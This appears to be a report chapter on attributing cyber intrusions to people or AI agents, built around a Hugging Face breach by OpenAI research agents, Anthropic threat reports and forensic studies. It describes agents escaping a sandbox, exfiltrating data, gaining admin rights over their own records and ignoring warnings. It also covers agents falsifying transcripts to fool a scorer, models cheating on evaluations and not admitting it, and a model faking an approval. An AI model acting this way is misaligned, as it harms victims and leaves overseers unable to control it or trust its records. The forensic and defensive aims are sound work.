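GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. They targeted about fifty organisations and used Claude to search for flaws in security products around the clock. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Stuxnet used four or five, which helped convince analysts that a government was responsible. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic calls the group's findings only possible zero-days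 and Stuxnet's developers also needed centrifuges. Still, an investigator who found several zero-days in an attack would now have to consider that students could be responsible.

The students' connection to the Chinese state is unclear. Their system gathered material that matched a state's intelligence priorities, and one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not say that the government ordered it. The students also focused their own hands-on work on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign-intelligence team.

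Another group, GTG-20006, spied on Ukrainian and other European governments and on makers of military drones. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state hackers whom the US government blames for the SolarWinds attack. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. Such rewriting will make it harder for analysts to connect attacks by comparing code. Anthropic could still cite a Russian-speaking operator, the group's methods and its choice of targets.

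Interest in unreleased models no longer indicates a state attacker either. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access, and all of them failed. The group wanted to use the model, and Anthropic does not report an attempt to copy its weights. But an investigator who knew only that someone was seeking an unreleased model might well have suspected a government.

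Several of these attackers ran their AI agents on stolen API keys. The keys' owners were billed and fell under suspicion because the AI provider's records attributed the activity to them. One French-speaking activist did this for a month, mixing requests with the owner's normal traffic. In the example case, a foreign service that stole the engineer's token could make its activity look like the engineer's in the same way.

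## What an intruder's behaviour shows about whether it is an AI

An account's name does not show who or what was using it, but the commands may help, because a person and an AI agent tend to work at different speeds and make different mistakes. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best public test of this because investigators can compare the signs with a known answer. The company had concluded by 16 July that an autonomous AI system was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later.

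### The forensic record

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's technical timeline of the attack. In the passages that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face sorts the roughly 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups, or "clusters", averaging fewer than three actions each. Hugging Face had retrieved the agents' own logs from their outside base, so most victims would have less evidence than it did.

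The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, lists behaviour that pointed to AI. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) analyses 510 files that the agents left in two public Hugging Face repositories over 8 hours 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July.

This evidence still comes from one attack, mostly by one unreleased model. To know how reliable a sign is, investigators would also need to know how often human intruders show it. Little such data exists, because security teams trying to stop an attack don't usually record whether an AI was involved.

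### What experts expected

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reported that gap in the data. It was published 16 days before the first recorded action in the Hugging Face attack. Its chapter on behaviour relies on only three of the 14 interviews conducted, with a cybersecurity practitioner, a researcher who models threats and an AI safety researcher. All three acknowledged that they had no well-documented case of an AI attacking on its own to judge from.

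The experts saw almost no difference between AI and human intruders in single actions, such as the response to a firewall that blocks a connection. Hugging Face's experience supports this. Willison reports that the company noted a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses. In the example case, the alert concerns a single transfer, so investigators would have to examine what the account did in the days and weeks before 02:10 to find a pattern.

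The experts thought an AI's campaign as a whole might look different from a human's. Human attackers often depend on other people, such as criminals who sell stolen passwords, whereas an AI could do everything itself and leave no sign of a purchase. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, found their 14 tokens in a public dataset. However, a state with its own hackers may not buy anything either, so the absence of a purchase does little to distinguish an AI from a foreign service.

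All three experts expected the best evidence to be how much work the intruder did relative to its goal. People have limited time and usually do the minimum. The practitioner contrasted a person who disguises one function in a program with an AI that disguises the whole program. The experts also expected a *capability-goal mismatch*, in which the intruder uses the skill of a state's hackers to achieve something trivial.

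The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have had broader tools than their goal required. They were trying to pass a test, but their tools could list everything in a cloud account, examine stored copies of hard drives and read the startup logs of virtual machines. The agents also changed a software image for reasons that HiddenLayer could not determine. But HiddenLayer adds that nothing about the tools distinguishes them from those of an attacker with much broader aims. An investigator can recognise the mismatch only after learning the goal, and until then the tools are good evidence of a spy with broad aims.

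### Speed and parallel sessions

Investigators can measure speed by counting simultaneous sessions and actions per hour. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The hourly averages allow for the record's late start on 9 July and early end on 13 July.

| Date | Recovered actions | Average per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
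| 9 July | 3,779 | 176 | Escape from the sandbox, setting up control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

On 11 July the intruder averaged one action every 11 seconds for 24 hours. One person could not keep that up while reading the results, but a simple script could easily go faster. Speed can therefore distinguish software from a person, but not an AI agent from a script. An AI agent is more likely when the intruder is fast and also adapts, basing each command on what the previous one found.

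HiddenLayer's files show this combination. In less than nine hours, the agents found three independent ways to take full control of a host machine and used four systems to send commands to the computers they had broken into. HiddenLayer estimates that a human team would normally spread such work over weeks or months.

Researchers at the security company Sysdig used similar reasoning in an earlier case, according to Zero Hunt. In less than an hour on 10 May 2026, an intruder broke into a data-analysis program, took two cloud credentials, used them to obtain a login key, opened eight short sessions on an internal server and copied a table of credentials from a database. Sysdig called the intrusion "AI-agent-led" and concluded that neither a person nor a ready-made script had done the work between those steps.

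Parallel sessions are harder to interpret. The agents at Hugging Face ran the same attack against six copies of one server within six minutes and got identical results, which suggests software rather than a person. But several people can also work at once, and an investigator who examines each session separately may miss the pattern. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, wrote for the training organisation SANS that each early probe was too weak on its own to trigger a serious alert.

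### Absence of rest

Regular pauses at lunchtime and at night helped American prosecutors link intrusions to Chinese army officers. Activity around the clock is only weak evidence against a human intruder. An AI agent needs no sleep, but scheduled jobs also run at night, and several people can work in shifts.

It is also easy to mistake an AI for a person. The agents at Hugging Face were nearly seven times as active on 11 July as on 10 July, and such an uneven pace can resemble a human schedule. The files that HiddenLayer collected stop at 01:38 UTC on 12 July, minutes after many of the agents had halted together. It was 03:38 in Paris, so an investigator could have supposed that an operator in Europe had stopped for the night.

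Accounts of an attack can also differ on when the intruder was most active. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* says that the post-mortem describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a fourth day of intense activity. In the daily counts, however, the second day was quiet and the third was the busiest. Timestamps are therefore a better starting point than a summary for inferring an operator's working hours.

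All three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed were sceptical of timing as a sign that an intruder is an AI. One expected a capable AI to work human hours, and another thought that an agent doing a long task step by step might work at a normal pace without intending to deceive.

### Failure and repetition

Fortune reported that most of the agents' actions failed. Hugging Face's staff had to find the few that mattered among thousands. Investigators can measure the share of attempts that fail and the time before the intruder tries something different. People tend to give up on unpromising routes because each attempt takes time and increases the risk of discovery, whereas an agent can try again with very little effort. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how the intruder changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders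 closed a path.

Persistence can be a misleading sign of an AI intruder. Automated scanners also fail thousands of times, although they do not usually learn from it, and state hackers can be very patient. Persistence also depends on the model. OpenAI had trained its research model to persist, so an agent built on another model may stop much sooner.

A more unusual sign was that the agents repeated work that had already succeeded. HiddenLayer found that they wrote the code for one login procedure at least three times. They also guessed file names one after another, although a single command would have listed them all. Limited memory could explain this, but the post-mortem favours the explanation that many agents were working without knowing what the others had done. METR's finding that about 700 agents took part supports that explanation.

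Repetition is therefore mainly a sign of poor coordination. It could also come from a disorganised group of people, and it might not appear if a single agent kept good notes. The example case involves one coding agent, so investigators should not expect its records to look as chaotic as Hugging Face's.

### Stray text and false rootkits

iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the activity logs at Hugging Face contained thousands of lines of incoherent text. Lee describes some of it as "agent monologues". A language model writes text at every step, and its *harness*, the software that connects it to tools, can send the model's reasoning to a tool as if it were a command. A person has little reason to type paragraphs of deliberation into a command line, so such text in the logs is probably the best single sign that a language model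 was involved.

The post-mortem advises investigators to treat malformed commands as routine noise but to look closely at leaked reasoning, because it suggests a fault in the harness or the model. An AI running without such a fault may leave no stray text, so a clean log does not rule out an AI. Stray text is also poor evidence of which model was responsible, because anyone can copy it, as somebody copied the Lazarus header into Olympic Destroyer.

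An AI agent can also leave evidence by making things up. During the GTG-1002 spying campaign, Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. If an agent tries credentials it has invented, the victim's log will show failed logins for accounts or keys that never existed. A few such failures are weak evidence of an AI, because people mistype passwords and criminals guess them. Many plausible but nonexistent credentials that follow the company's naming style would be harder to explain without an AI.

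Misleading evidence caused more work at Hugging Face. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across its network, and this harmless code closely resembled *rootkits*, malicious programs that hide an intruder's continuing access to a computer. The responders rebuilt any system where they could not tell the difference, and in the end rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure.

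An investigator who took that code for real rootkits would have had good reason to suspect espionage, since a rootkit suggests that the intruder plans to stay. Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, also mentioned "decoy activity", which sounds like a deliberate distraction, but did not specify what the decoys were. If they included the exercise code, the word "decoy" wrongly implied intent, because Lee says the agents fabricated evidence without meaning to.

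### Choices that no person would make

Intruders send instructions to the computers they have broken into through a channel that security staff call *command and control*. The agents ran part of this channel through Hugging Face's own public platform. According to iTnews, the post-mortem concluded that no human would have done something so clumsy.

Human attackers have long hidden instructions on popular websites because the traffic looks ordinary, so doing this does not by itself show that an intruder is an AI. The agents' use of the platform was stranger. They encrypted much of what they collected, but they left encryption keys behind and put a working cloud credential where any visitor could have taken it. At one point they shut down a program that was maintaining their own access and started another copy, although several duplicates were already running.

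The agents' skill was just as uneven. On one day they wrote properly constructed encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials. Investigators commonly judge an attacker by the best tool they find, and HiddenLayer concludes that this method failed here. The mixture suggests an AI more than either tool does alone, although a team with one expert and several beginners might leave a similar mixture.

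Other choices were ones a human might also have made. Every time the agents sent the cloud service a command that could have destroyed something, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A careful engineer or a spy who wanted to avoid attention might do the same. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public evidence, found that agents had tried to remove traces of their work and that one had labelled servers and credentials "LOOT". Models learn from what people write, so hackers' slang does not show that a human hacker was present.

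### Response to decoys and warnings

Defenders can also test how an intruder reacts to a *honeypot*, a fake system or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any attempt to use one is a strong sign of an intrusion. The post-mortem recommends placing many honeypots, because current agents have difficulty telling them from real systems and credentials.

A honeypot helps more with detecting an intruder than with identifying it, since careless people and automated scanners use fake credentials too. The intruder's next move may be more informative. A person who realises that a credential was bait will probably become more careful or leave, whereas an agent may try the next one. Swarm traces reports that OpenAI's agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

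This difference may not last. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra usually recognised that the results it was getting were fabricated. An agent that suspicious might avoid a honeypot or treat it as part of a test, so an intruder that avoids one is not necessarily human.

### Signs of a human presence

Investigators can also look for evidence that a person was physically present. The most useful record may come from a *hardware security key*, a small device that completes a login or approves an action only after somebody touches it, which an AI agent running on a server cannot do.

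| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Door badge | Somebody presented that card at that door | Who carried the card, and what they did at a computer |
| Physical keyboard | Somebody pressed keys on that machine | Whether the typing produced the suspicious command or something else |
| Touch on a security key | Somebody was with the key and touched it when asked | Who it was, whether they understood the request, and who or what used the login afterwards |

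In the example case, suppose somebody touched the engineer's key at 18:05 to log in, the login remained valid for 12 hours, and the engineer's badge left the building at 18:30. These records show that a person started the session, but not who or what was using it when the transfer began at 02:10. The engineer could have connected from home, a thief could have taken over the session, or the coding agent could have been working in it all night.

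A touch of the security key at 02:10 would be much more informative if the system required one for that particular transfer, because an agent acting entirely alone could not have provided it. But an agent could have requested the transfer, and the engineer could have approved it half asleep, believing it was a routine backup. A key with a fingerprint reader would help show who touched it, but not what the engineer believed.

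Finding no physical evidence proves less than finding some, because a person could have logged in remotely or scheduled the transfer earlier. Keyboard records have a similar weakness, because people often paste commands or run saved scripts. Many companies do not keep such records.

The problem is hardest when an agent runs on an employee's own computer. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that such an agent's traces are indistinguishable from the user's, because both use the same hardware, browser and network connection. He thought looking for technical differences was futile, and recommended monitoring agents as if they were people. This makes sense for detecting harm, since the company needs to stop a suspicious transfer whoever started it, but for attribution it would leave the employee as the suspect.

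### Whose AI it was

The intruder's behaviour at Hugging Face correctly suggested an AI, but it did not identify OpenAI as the source. The two companies established that only by comparing their evidence. The speed, repetition and stray text would have looked much the same if a criminal had been running the same model.

The behaviour also could not show whether someone had ordered the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI calls its models' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. OpenAI could say this because it knew what it had asked the models to do, whereas Hugging Face's servers received only the resulting commands. HiddenLayer likewise says that its files cannot show intent or motive.

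Human direction can leave few traces. The people behind GTG-1002 needed only minutes to approve work that had taken Claude hours, and a victim might not notice so short a pause or might blame a slow connection. The post-mortem warns that its signs may not be reliable when experienced people direct the agents, or as models and harnesses improve. The practitioner whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed suggested that a mixture of human and AI work may become normal in cyberattacks. In that case, finding an AI conducting an intrusion would be unremarkable, and investigators would need the records of whoever was running it to learn who had given it which instructions.

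## Tying an action to a model run, its owner and its instructions

The records of whoever was running an AI agent can help investigators determine which run produced an action, who owns that run, and why the agent acted. The agent may have followed an order, inferred the action from a vague instruction, or acted unprompted. An outsider may also have induced the action by tampering with the model or by planting hostile text where the agent would read it.

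Identifying the model run, its owner or the source of its instructions does not settle the other two. In Anthropic's authorised exercise of February 2026, the records would have led directly to one Claude Code session and the employee who started it, but that employee had pasted in the instruction from someone else's email.

### Finding the run

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the traces left by one agent, OpenClaw. This open-source personal assistant runs on the user's own machine and uses a language model to make its decisions. They performed one action at a time and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one.

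The session transcript, a file containing the user's messages, the model's visible reasoning and the agent's tool calls, was the richest evidence. Each call has an identifier and the exact arguments, and its result has the same identifier and a timestamp. A separate log records when calls start and end. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone or something may have altered the transcript.

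In the example case, investigators would look for a run whose commands opened a connection to the rented server at 02:10. A run that was merely active then is a much weaker match, because the agent could have been fixing a bug while someone else used the token. To trace ROME, Alibaba's team had to match the times and then examine the commands.

Some of these records disappear quickly. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours, and its list of sub-agent runs may keep an entry for only an hour. Transcripts last longer because deleting a session only renames the file. Retention limits differ on other systems, but investigators who spend their first two days on the engineer's laptop could lose evidence about the agent.

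### From the victim's evidence to the owner

In the example case, one company holds both the network logs and the run records. A victim elsewhere usually has only its own logs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting gap. The victim sees the agent's messages or commands but cannot tell which vendor's model produced them. The vendor, which runs the model for its customers, records each request under an account but cannot see what the agent does with the answer. Neither set of records contains anything that links it to the other. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in this position until they compared their evidence.

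Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already trace individual incidents with company records, payment trails and court orders, and that human attackers create the same difficulty. They worry that agents may cause incidents faster than several organisations can piece the evidence together.

They propose sending a signal through the agent into the vendor's records. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, would run the protocol in four steps:

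1. The authority places distinctive content, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it, for example in a reply to a scam message.
2. It notes when the agent read the canary and asks each participating vendor to search a short period around that time.
3. The vendor checks every session in that period for the canary.
4. The vendor produces a ranked list of matching sessions, which it can send to the authority or act on itself, for example by suspending an account.

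The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference code. In the tests with operators who were not trying to hide, the vendor's search recovered every code planted in a conversation. Such a canary works only if the agent's software passes the code to the model intact, and some programs shorten or summarise a web page first.

For operators who do try to hide, the researchers used combinations of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and the topic of conversation. Rewording a message usually doesn't change these features. The authority secretly chooses several features from a long list, and the vendor reports a match when it detects enough of them. The results below are for five features.

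| What the agent was reading | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found when the operator knew the list and tried to remove the features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Removing the features also harmed the agent's own work. In separate hacking trials, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%.

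The last column matters most to anyone who might be wrongly accused. If 1,000 unmarked sessions were active during the search period, the vendor would wrongly match about 106 of them in the web setting and 15 in the conversation setting. With nine features and a threshold of six, the researchers reduced wrong matches in the conversation setting to about 2 in 1,000, but they missed 21% of the marked sessions. A match is therefore a lead for investigators to check.

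The protocol normally requires an agent that is still active and will read the canary. But Chocron and colleagues also allow the vendor to search for any string the agent has read, if it is long enough and unique within the period. In principle, Hugging Face could have sent vendors a distinctive string from one of its servers' replies. OpenAI would then have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

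The protocol would not help after a successful self-exfiltration. A copy of the model on a rented server makes no requests to a vendor, and Chocron and colleagues exclude models that operators run on their own machines. They also assume that the vendor searches honestly, which is harder to rely on when the vendor's own agent is a suspect. The protocol identifies an account, whose holder may have had a key stolen, as in several of the campaigns that Anthropic described in September 2026.

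### Ordered, inferred, begun or induced

Once investigators have identified the run, they can look for what prompted the action. Gruber and Hilgert suggest checking whether the agent's reasoning referred to a user's message, a saved memory, a scheduled task or only its own earlier reasoning. They then classify the action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate.

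This classification has no separate category for outside interference. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists forms of interference including poisoned training data, a backdoor in the model, hostile instructions in material the agent reads, and a substituted model. It also tells investigators to consider that nobody attacked the system and the model did harm while working as built.

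Combining the two lists gives five possible findings in the example case:

| Origin of the transfer | What the run records might contain |
|---|---|
| Ordered | A message from the engineer asking the agent to copy the data to the rented server |
| Inferred | A request to back up a project, followed by reasoning that selects an outside server |
| Begun by the agent | No request that the transfer would serve, and reasoning that proposes it |
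| Induced by an outsider | A document, opened shortly before 02:10, with instructions to make the transfer |
| Indeterminate | Missing or contradictory entries |

A model that somebody tampered with during training could leave the same run records as one that began the transfer unprompted. Investigators would have to examine the model and its training data to tell the two cases apart.

Real cases can fall between the categories. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company. The model could not reach the target, found a real website with the same name, and broke into that instead. Anthropic had ordered an attack, but not on this victim, so the act is best classed as inferred. The model is not solely to blame, because Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without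 internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error.

Labels in the records can also mislead. When an OpenClaw agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript records the parent agent's messages under the role "user". An investigator who opened only that file would conclude that a person had ordered the act. Gruber and Hilgert recommend using the session identifiers to find the parent's transcript.

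OpenAI's agents also received requests and assignments from other agents on the message board, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

Investigators should also distinguish what a transcript contains from what the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final answer, not the reasoning or tool calls. If the engineer's agent wrote a plan to move a terabyte abroad, finding that plan in the transcript does not prove that the engineer read it.

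### Full, partial or no access to the model

How much investigators can establish depends on their level of access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify as white-box, grey-box or black-box.

**Full access** includes the model's weights and training data as well as the records of its use. Investigators can test whether particular training examples or a backdoor contributed to the act. These tests can suggest a cause but not prove it, and for large models they are often approximate.

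**Partial access** covers prompts, logs and tool calls but not the weights. A company that uses another developer's model usually has this level of access. It can reconstruct what the agent read and did, and test whether a suspicious document triggers the same behaviour.

An outside investigator with **no access** has only the system's inputs, outputs and timing to work from. They can show that the behaviour recurs, perhaps using a substitute model, but cannot reliably say why. The provider may also have updated the model since the incident.

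Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply this scheme to an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm finds with medium confidence that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. A regulator sees a pattern of harm but has low confidence because it cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs. The scheme is sensible, but nobody has tested it across real investigations.

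The exact text in the model's context when it acted is among the first evidence to be lost, and it may survive only if someone was already recording it. The weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer. An AI company investigating its own model may have all of this evidence, but it also has an interest in the result.

AI companies have given outside investigators less than full access. At OpenAI, METR could read the agents' raw reasoning but could not query the main model involved or search the company's systems directly. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered. METR has since signed a broader agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, to investigate incidents in Anthropic's own tests. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

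### Separate identities for people and agents

In the example case, investigators have to search the run records because the engineer and the coding agent share a token. If the company had issued the agent its own credential, the 02:10 alert would have shown whose credential was used to start the transfer. The security team would have known on the first night whether to begin with the agent's records or the engineer's account.

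Ideally, the record would identify the agent, the run, and the person the agent was working for. Without a separate identity for each run, several runs can look like one actor, as happened when separate Mythos 5 runs used the same GitHub account. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) reports that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to the human who granted it, so for now a company that wants this link has to build it.

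Giving the engineer and the agent separate credentials helps only if the company stops each from using the other's. An agent on the engineer's laptop may be able to read the engineer's token, and the engineer may be able to use the agent's. The log would still show the correct credential, but investigators would have to work out who or what had used it.

### How far to trust run records

Sardianos and colleagues start from the problem that the record is "produced by the suspects". METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, with the stated aim of fooling an automated scorer. An investigator therefore cannot assume a transcript is accurate just because the operator supplied it in good faith.

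An agent's own account is even weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an AISI study of five leading models, each of which cheated in some of its 475 test runs. When asked, the models named their misconduct and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone, but an unreliable answer can still mislead an investigator. Visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker record because frontier models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

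Records that the agent can't create or alter deserve more weight. A firewall counts the bytes leaving the network regardless of what the agent writes about them. If it shows a terabyte going to the rented server and the agent's transcript shows no transfer, either the transcript is incomplete or something else sent the data.

The HANSARD design would place independent recorders at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory, or delegates work. Each recorder would number its entries and add to each one a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. A changed entry would break the chain of fingerprints, and a missing entry would leave a gap in the numbers. The numbering matters because an unaltered log can still be missing its most important entry. But the numbering cannot reveal an act that bypassed all five recorders.

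Investigators also need to check whether agents could have tampered with a record. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

Gaps in records often have innocent causes. Most of the transcripts METR received were missing a small amount of activity, partly because OpenAI's systems had reset the agents' working environments. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A missing stretch at 02:10 would be a reason to check other records, but would not by itself show that the agent had hidden something.

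Sardianos and colleagues would limit what investigators may claim according to the quality of the record:

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A plausible story based on ordinary logs | A hypothesis |
| A sealed record with proof that nothing has changed or gone missing | A description of what happened |
| The same, plus replays that test what made a difference | A cause |
| The same, plus independent records from separate organisations | A named person or organisation as responsible |

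By this standard, a log that shows only the engineer's token supports no more than a hypothesis about the engineer. The standard is demanding, and a company may have to suspend a token or call the police long before meeting it. HANSARD is also only a design, and its cost at full scale is unknown. But the table is a useful warning against naming a culprit from a log entry alone.

### What a replay can and cannot prove

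Investigators can also restart the model from a recorded point to see whether it repeats the action, but it may not, even if the record is accurate. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically each time. Given the same request for a reminder, it might create a scheduled task or edit a file of periodic duties.

Sometimes the model is no longer available. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that most of the agents had used, and said that even its own researchers could not run it.

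Even a high repeat rate, such as the one Kumari reported from Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5, does not show why a model acted. The model might repeat an action to finish its task, to obey what it took for an order, or to pursue its own aim. Asking the model doesn't establish which reason applies, because Mythos 5's answers were inconsistent with its actions, as The Indian Express noted.

Replays are more useful for testing causes. Suppose the coding agent in the example case had opened a document containing instructions to make the transfer. In a sealed environment, the company replays the run 20 times with the document and 20 times without it. The agent attempts the transfer in 16 of the runs with the document and 1 of the runs without it. This difference would be good evidence that the document prompted the transfer. Investigators would still have to find out who wrote the document, and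 the engineer would be one possibility.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Under a common test of causation, a participant caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that participant. This test can fail when many agents are interchangeable. In the attack on Hugging Face, removing almost any one of the roughly 700 agents would probably have changed little, so applying the test to each agent separately could lead to the conclusion that none of them caused the break-in.

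Sardianos and colleagues propose measuring the group as well as its members. Let *v* be the amount by which the probability of harm falls when investigators replay the incident without a given agent or group. They then calculate

ρ = (*v* for all agents together − the sum of *v* for each agent alone) ÷ *v* for all agents together.

Suppose three agents copy a model out of a company. In the first version, any one of them could have done it alone. Removing one changes nothing, while removing all three prevents the theft, so ρ = (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. In the second version, one agent finds a password, another opens the connection and the third sends the file. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, so ρ = (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2.

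The design also assigns responsibility with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. It gives each agent one third in both versions, so the shares alone don't show whether stopping one agent could have prevented the theft. A single working control could have prevented it in the chain of agents. If the agents were interchangeable, stopping one would have achieved nothing, and investigators should look at how the company ran the group.

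Some agents did more than most in the Hugging Face attack. According to METR, one agent found the working access tokens and later the dataset flaw, and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. A coordinating agent also had wide influence. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments from it, directly or through others. But if the first agent hadn't found the tokens, another might have found them an hour later. Only replays could test that, and they would require the model, which OpenAI has restricted access to.

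The numbers need caution because nobody has calibrated ρ against incidents with known causes, and Sardianos and colleagues cite a study that found no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched human judgement. The researchers therefore report causes and shares of responsibility separately from accountability, which they assign to the people or organisations behind the agents according to what each could have foreseen and controlled. All the agents at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's tests, so finding the accountable organisation did not require ranking 700 agents. If the agents had belonged to several companies, each company would have held only part of the record.

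## Weighing three suspects: a worked calculation

In the example case, an investigator can explain most of the evidence by blaming the engineer, the foreign service or the model, but some explanations fit better than others. *Bayes' rule*, a theorem of probability, converts those differences into a probability for each suspect. The investigator starts with how likely each suspect seemed before the evidence arrived, multiplies that by how likely the evidence would be if that suspect were guilty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As a formula, with H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence:

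P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the *prior*, P(E | H) the *likelihood* and P(H | E) the *posterior*. P(E) is the same for every suspect, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. When new evidence arrives, the posterior becomes the prior for the next calculation.

All probabilities and costs in the example below are invented for illustration. The calculation assumes that the transfer was a theft. It also assumes, at first, that exactly one of the three suspects was responsible and acted alone.

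### From the token to the run records

Suppose the investigators' priors are 0.55 for the engineer, 0.40 for a foreign service and 0.05 for the model. They then find three signs. The thief used the engineer's token. In the days before the alert, that token had opened many parallel sessions at machine speed. Several smaller transfers had also gone to the same rented server, each while the coding agent was running, though the agent ran for only a small part of the week.

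| | Engineer | Foreign service | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of the token's use | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Posterior | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood of fast parallel sessions | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Posterior | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of transfers coinciding with agent runs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Posterior | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

For the token, the three products are 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.200 and 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030. They add up to 0.725, so the engineer's probability is 0.495 ÷ 0.725 = 0.68. The token put the engineer's name on the alert, but it changes the probabilities little because a spy or the agent might well have used it too. The timing of the transfers matters far more, since it is 18 times as likely if the agent is guilty as it is if either of the other suspects is.

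The engineer's 0.05 in that row is the chance of seeing such timing if the engineer did it, not the chance that the engineer did it, which is still 0.20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls confusing the two the *prosecutor's fallacy*. In its example, a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. A careless juror concludes that the blood is 95% likely to be the defendant's. If the prior probability was 1%, the right answer is about 17%.

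### An account in the engineer's name

The investigators next discover a storage account in the engineer's name that holds some of the stolen data. They put the chance of finding such an account at 0.6 if the engineer is guilty and 0.1 if a foreign service is. The result then depends on the figure they choose for the model:

| Chance of finding the account if the model is guilty | Engineer | Foreign service | Model |
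|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

If the model's figure is 0.01, the account is nearly conclusive evidence against the engineer. If it is 0.3, which allows that the model could have planted the account, the model remains the main suspect. At about 0.17, the model and the engineer are equally likely to be responsible. A foreign service might also have planted the account, but raising its figure to 0.3 as well only reduces the model's probability from 0.61 to 0.56.

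The verdict therefore depends on how easily somebody other than the engineer could have created the account. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014) names the ease of planting false evidence as one reason attribution is difficult, and proposes a formal system for reasoning from conflicting evidence. But to decide whether 0.01 or 0.3 is right for this account, investigators have to find out what was needed to open it, and no formal system can do that for them. If the provider required a touch on the engineer's security key, 0.01 may be reasonable. If the agent's ordinary permissions were enough, 0.01 is much too low.

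A figure of 0.3 would be high if it covered only framing, since there is no public case of an AI planting evidence to get someone else blamed. But it also covers other reasons an agent might open an account in its user's name, such as needing storage or making its work look authorised. Gemini 3.1 Pro made its work look authorised by recording a colleague as an approver.

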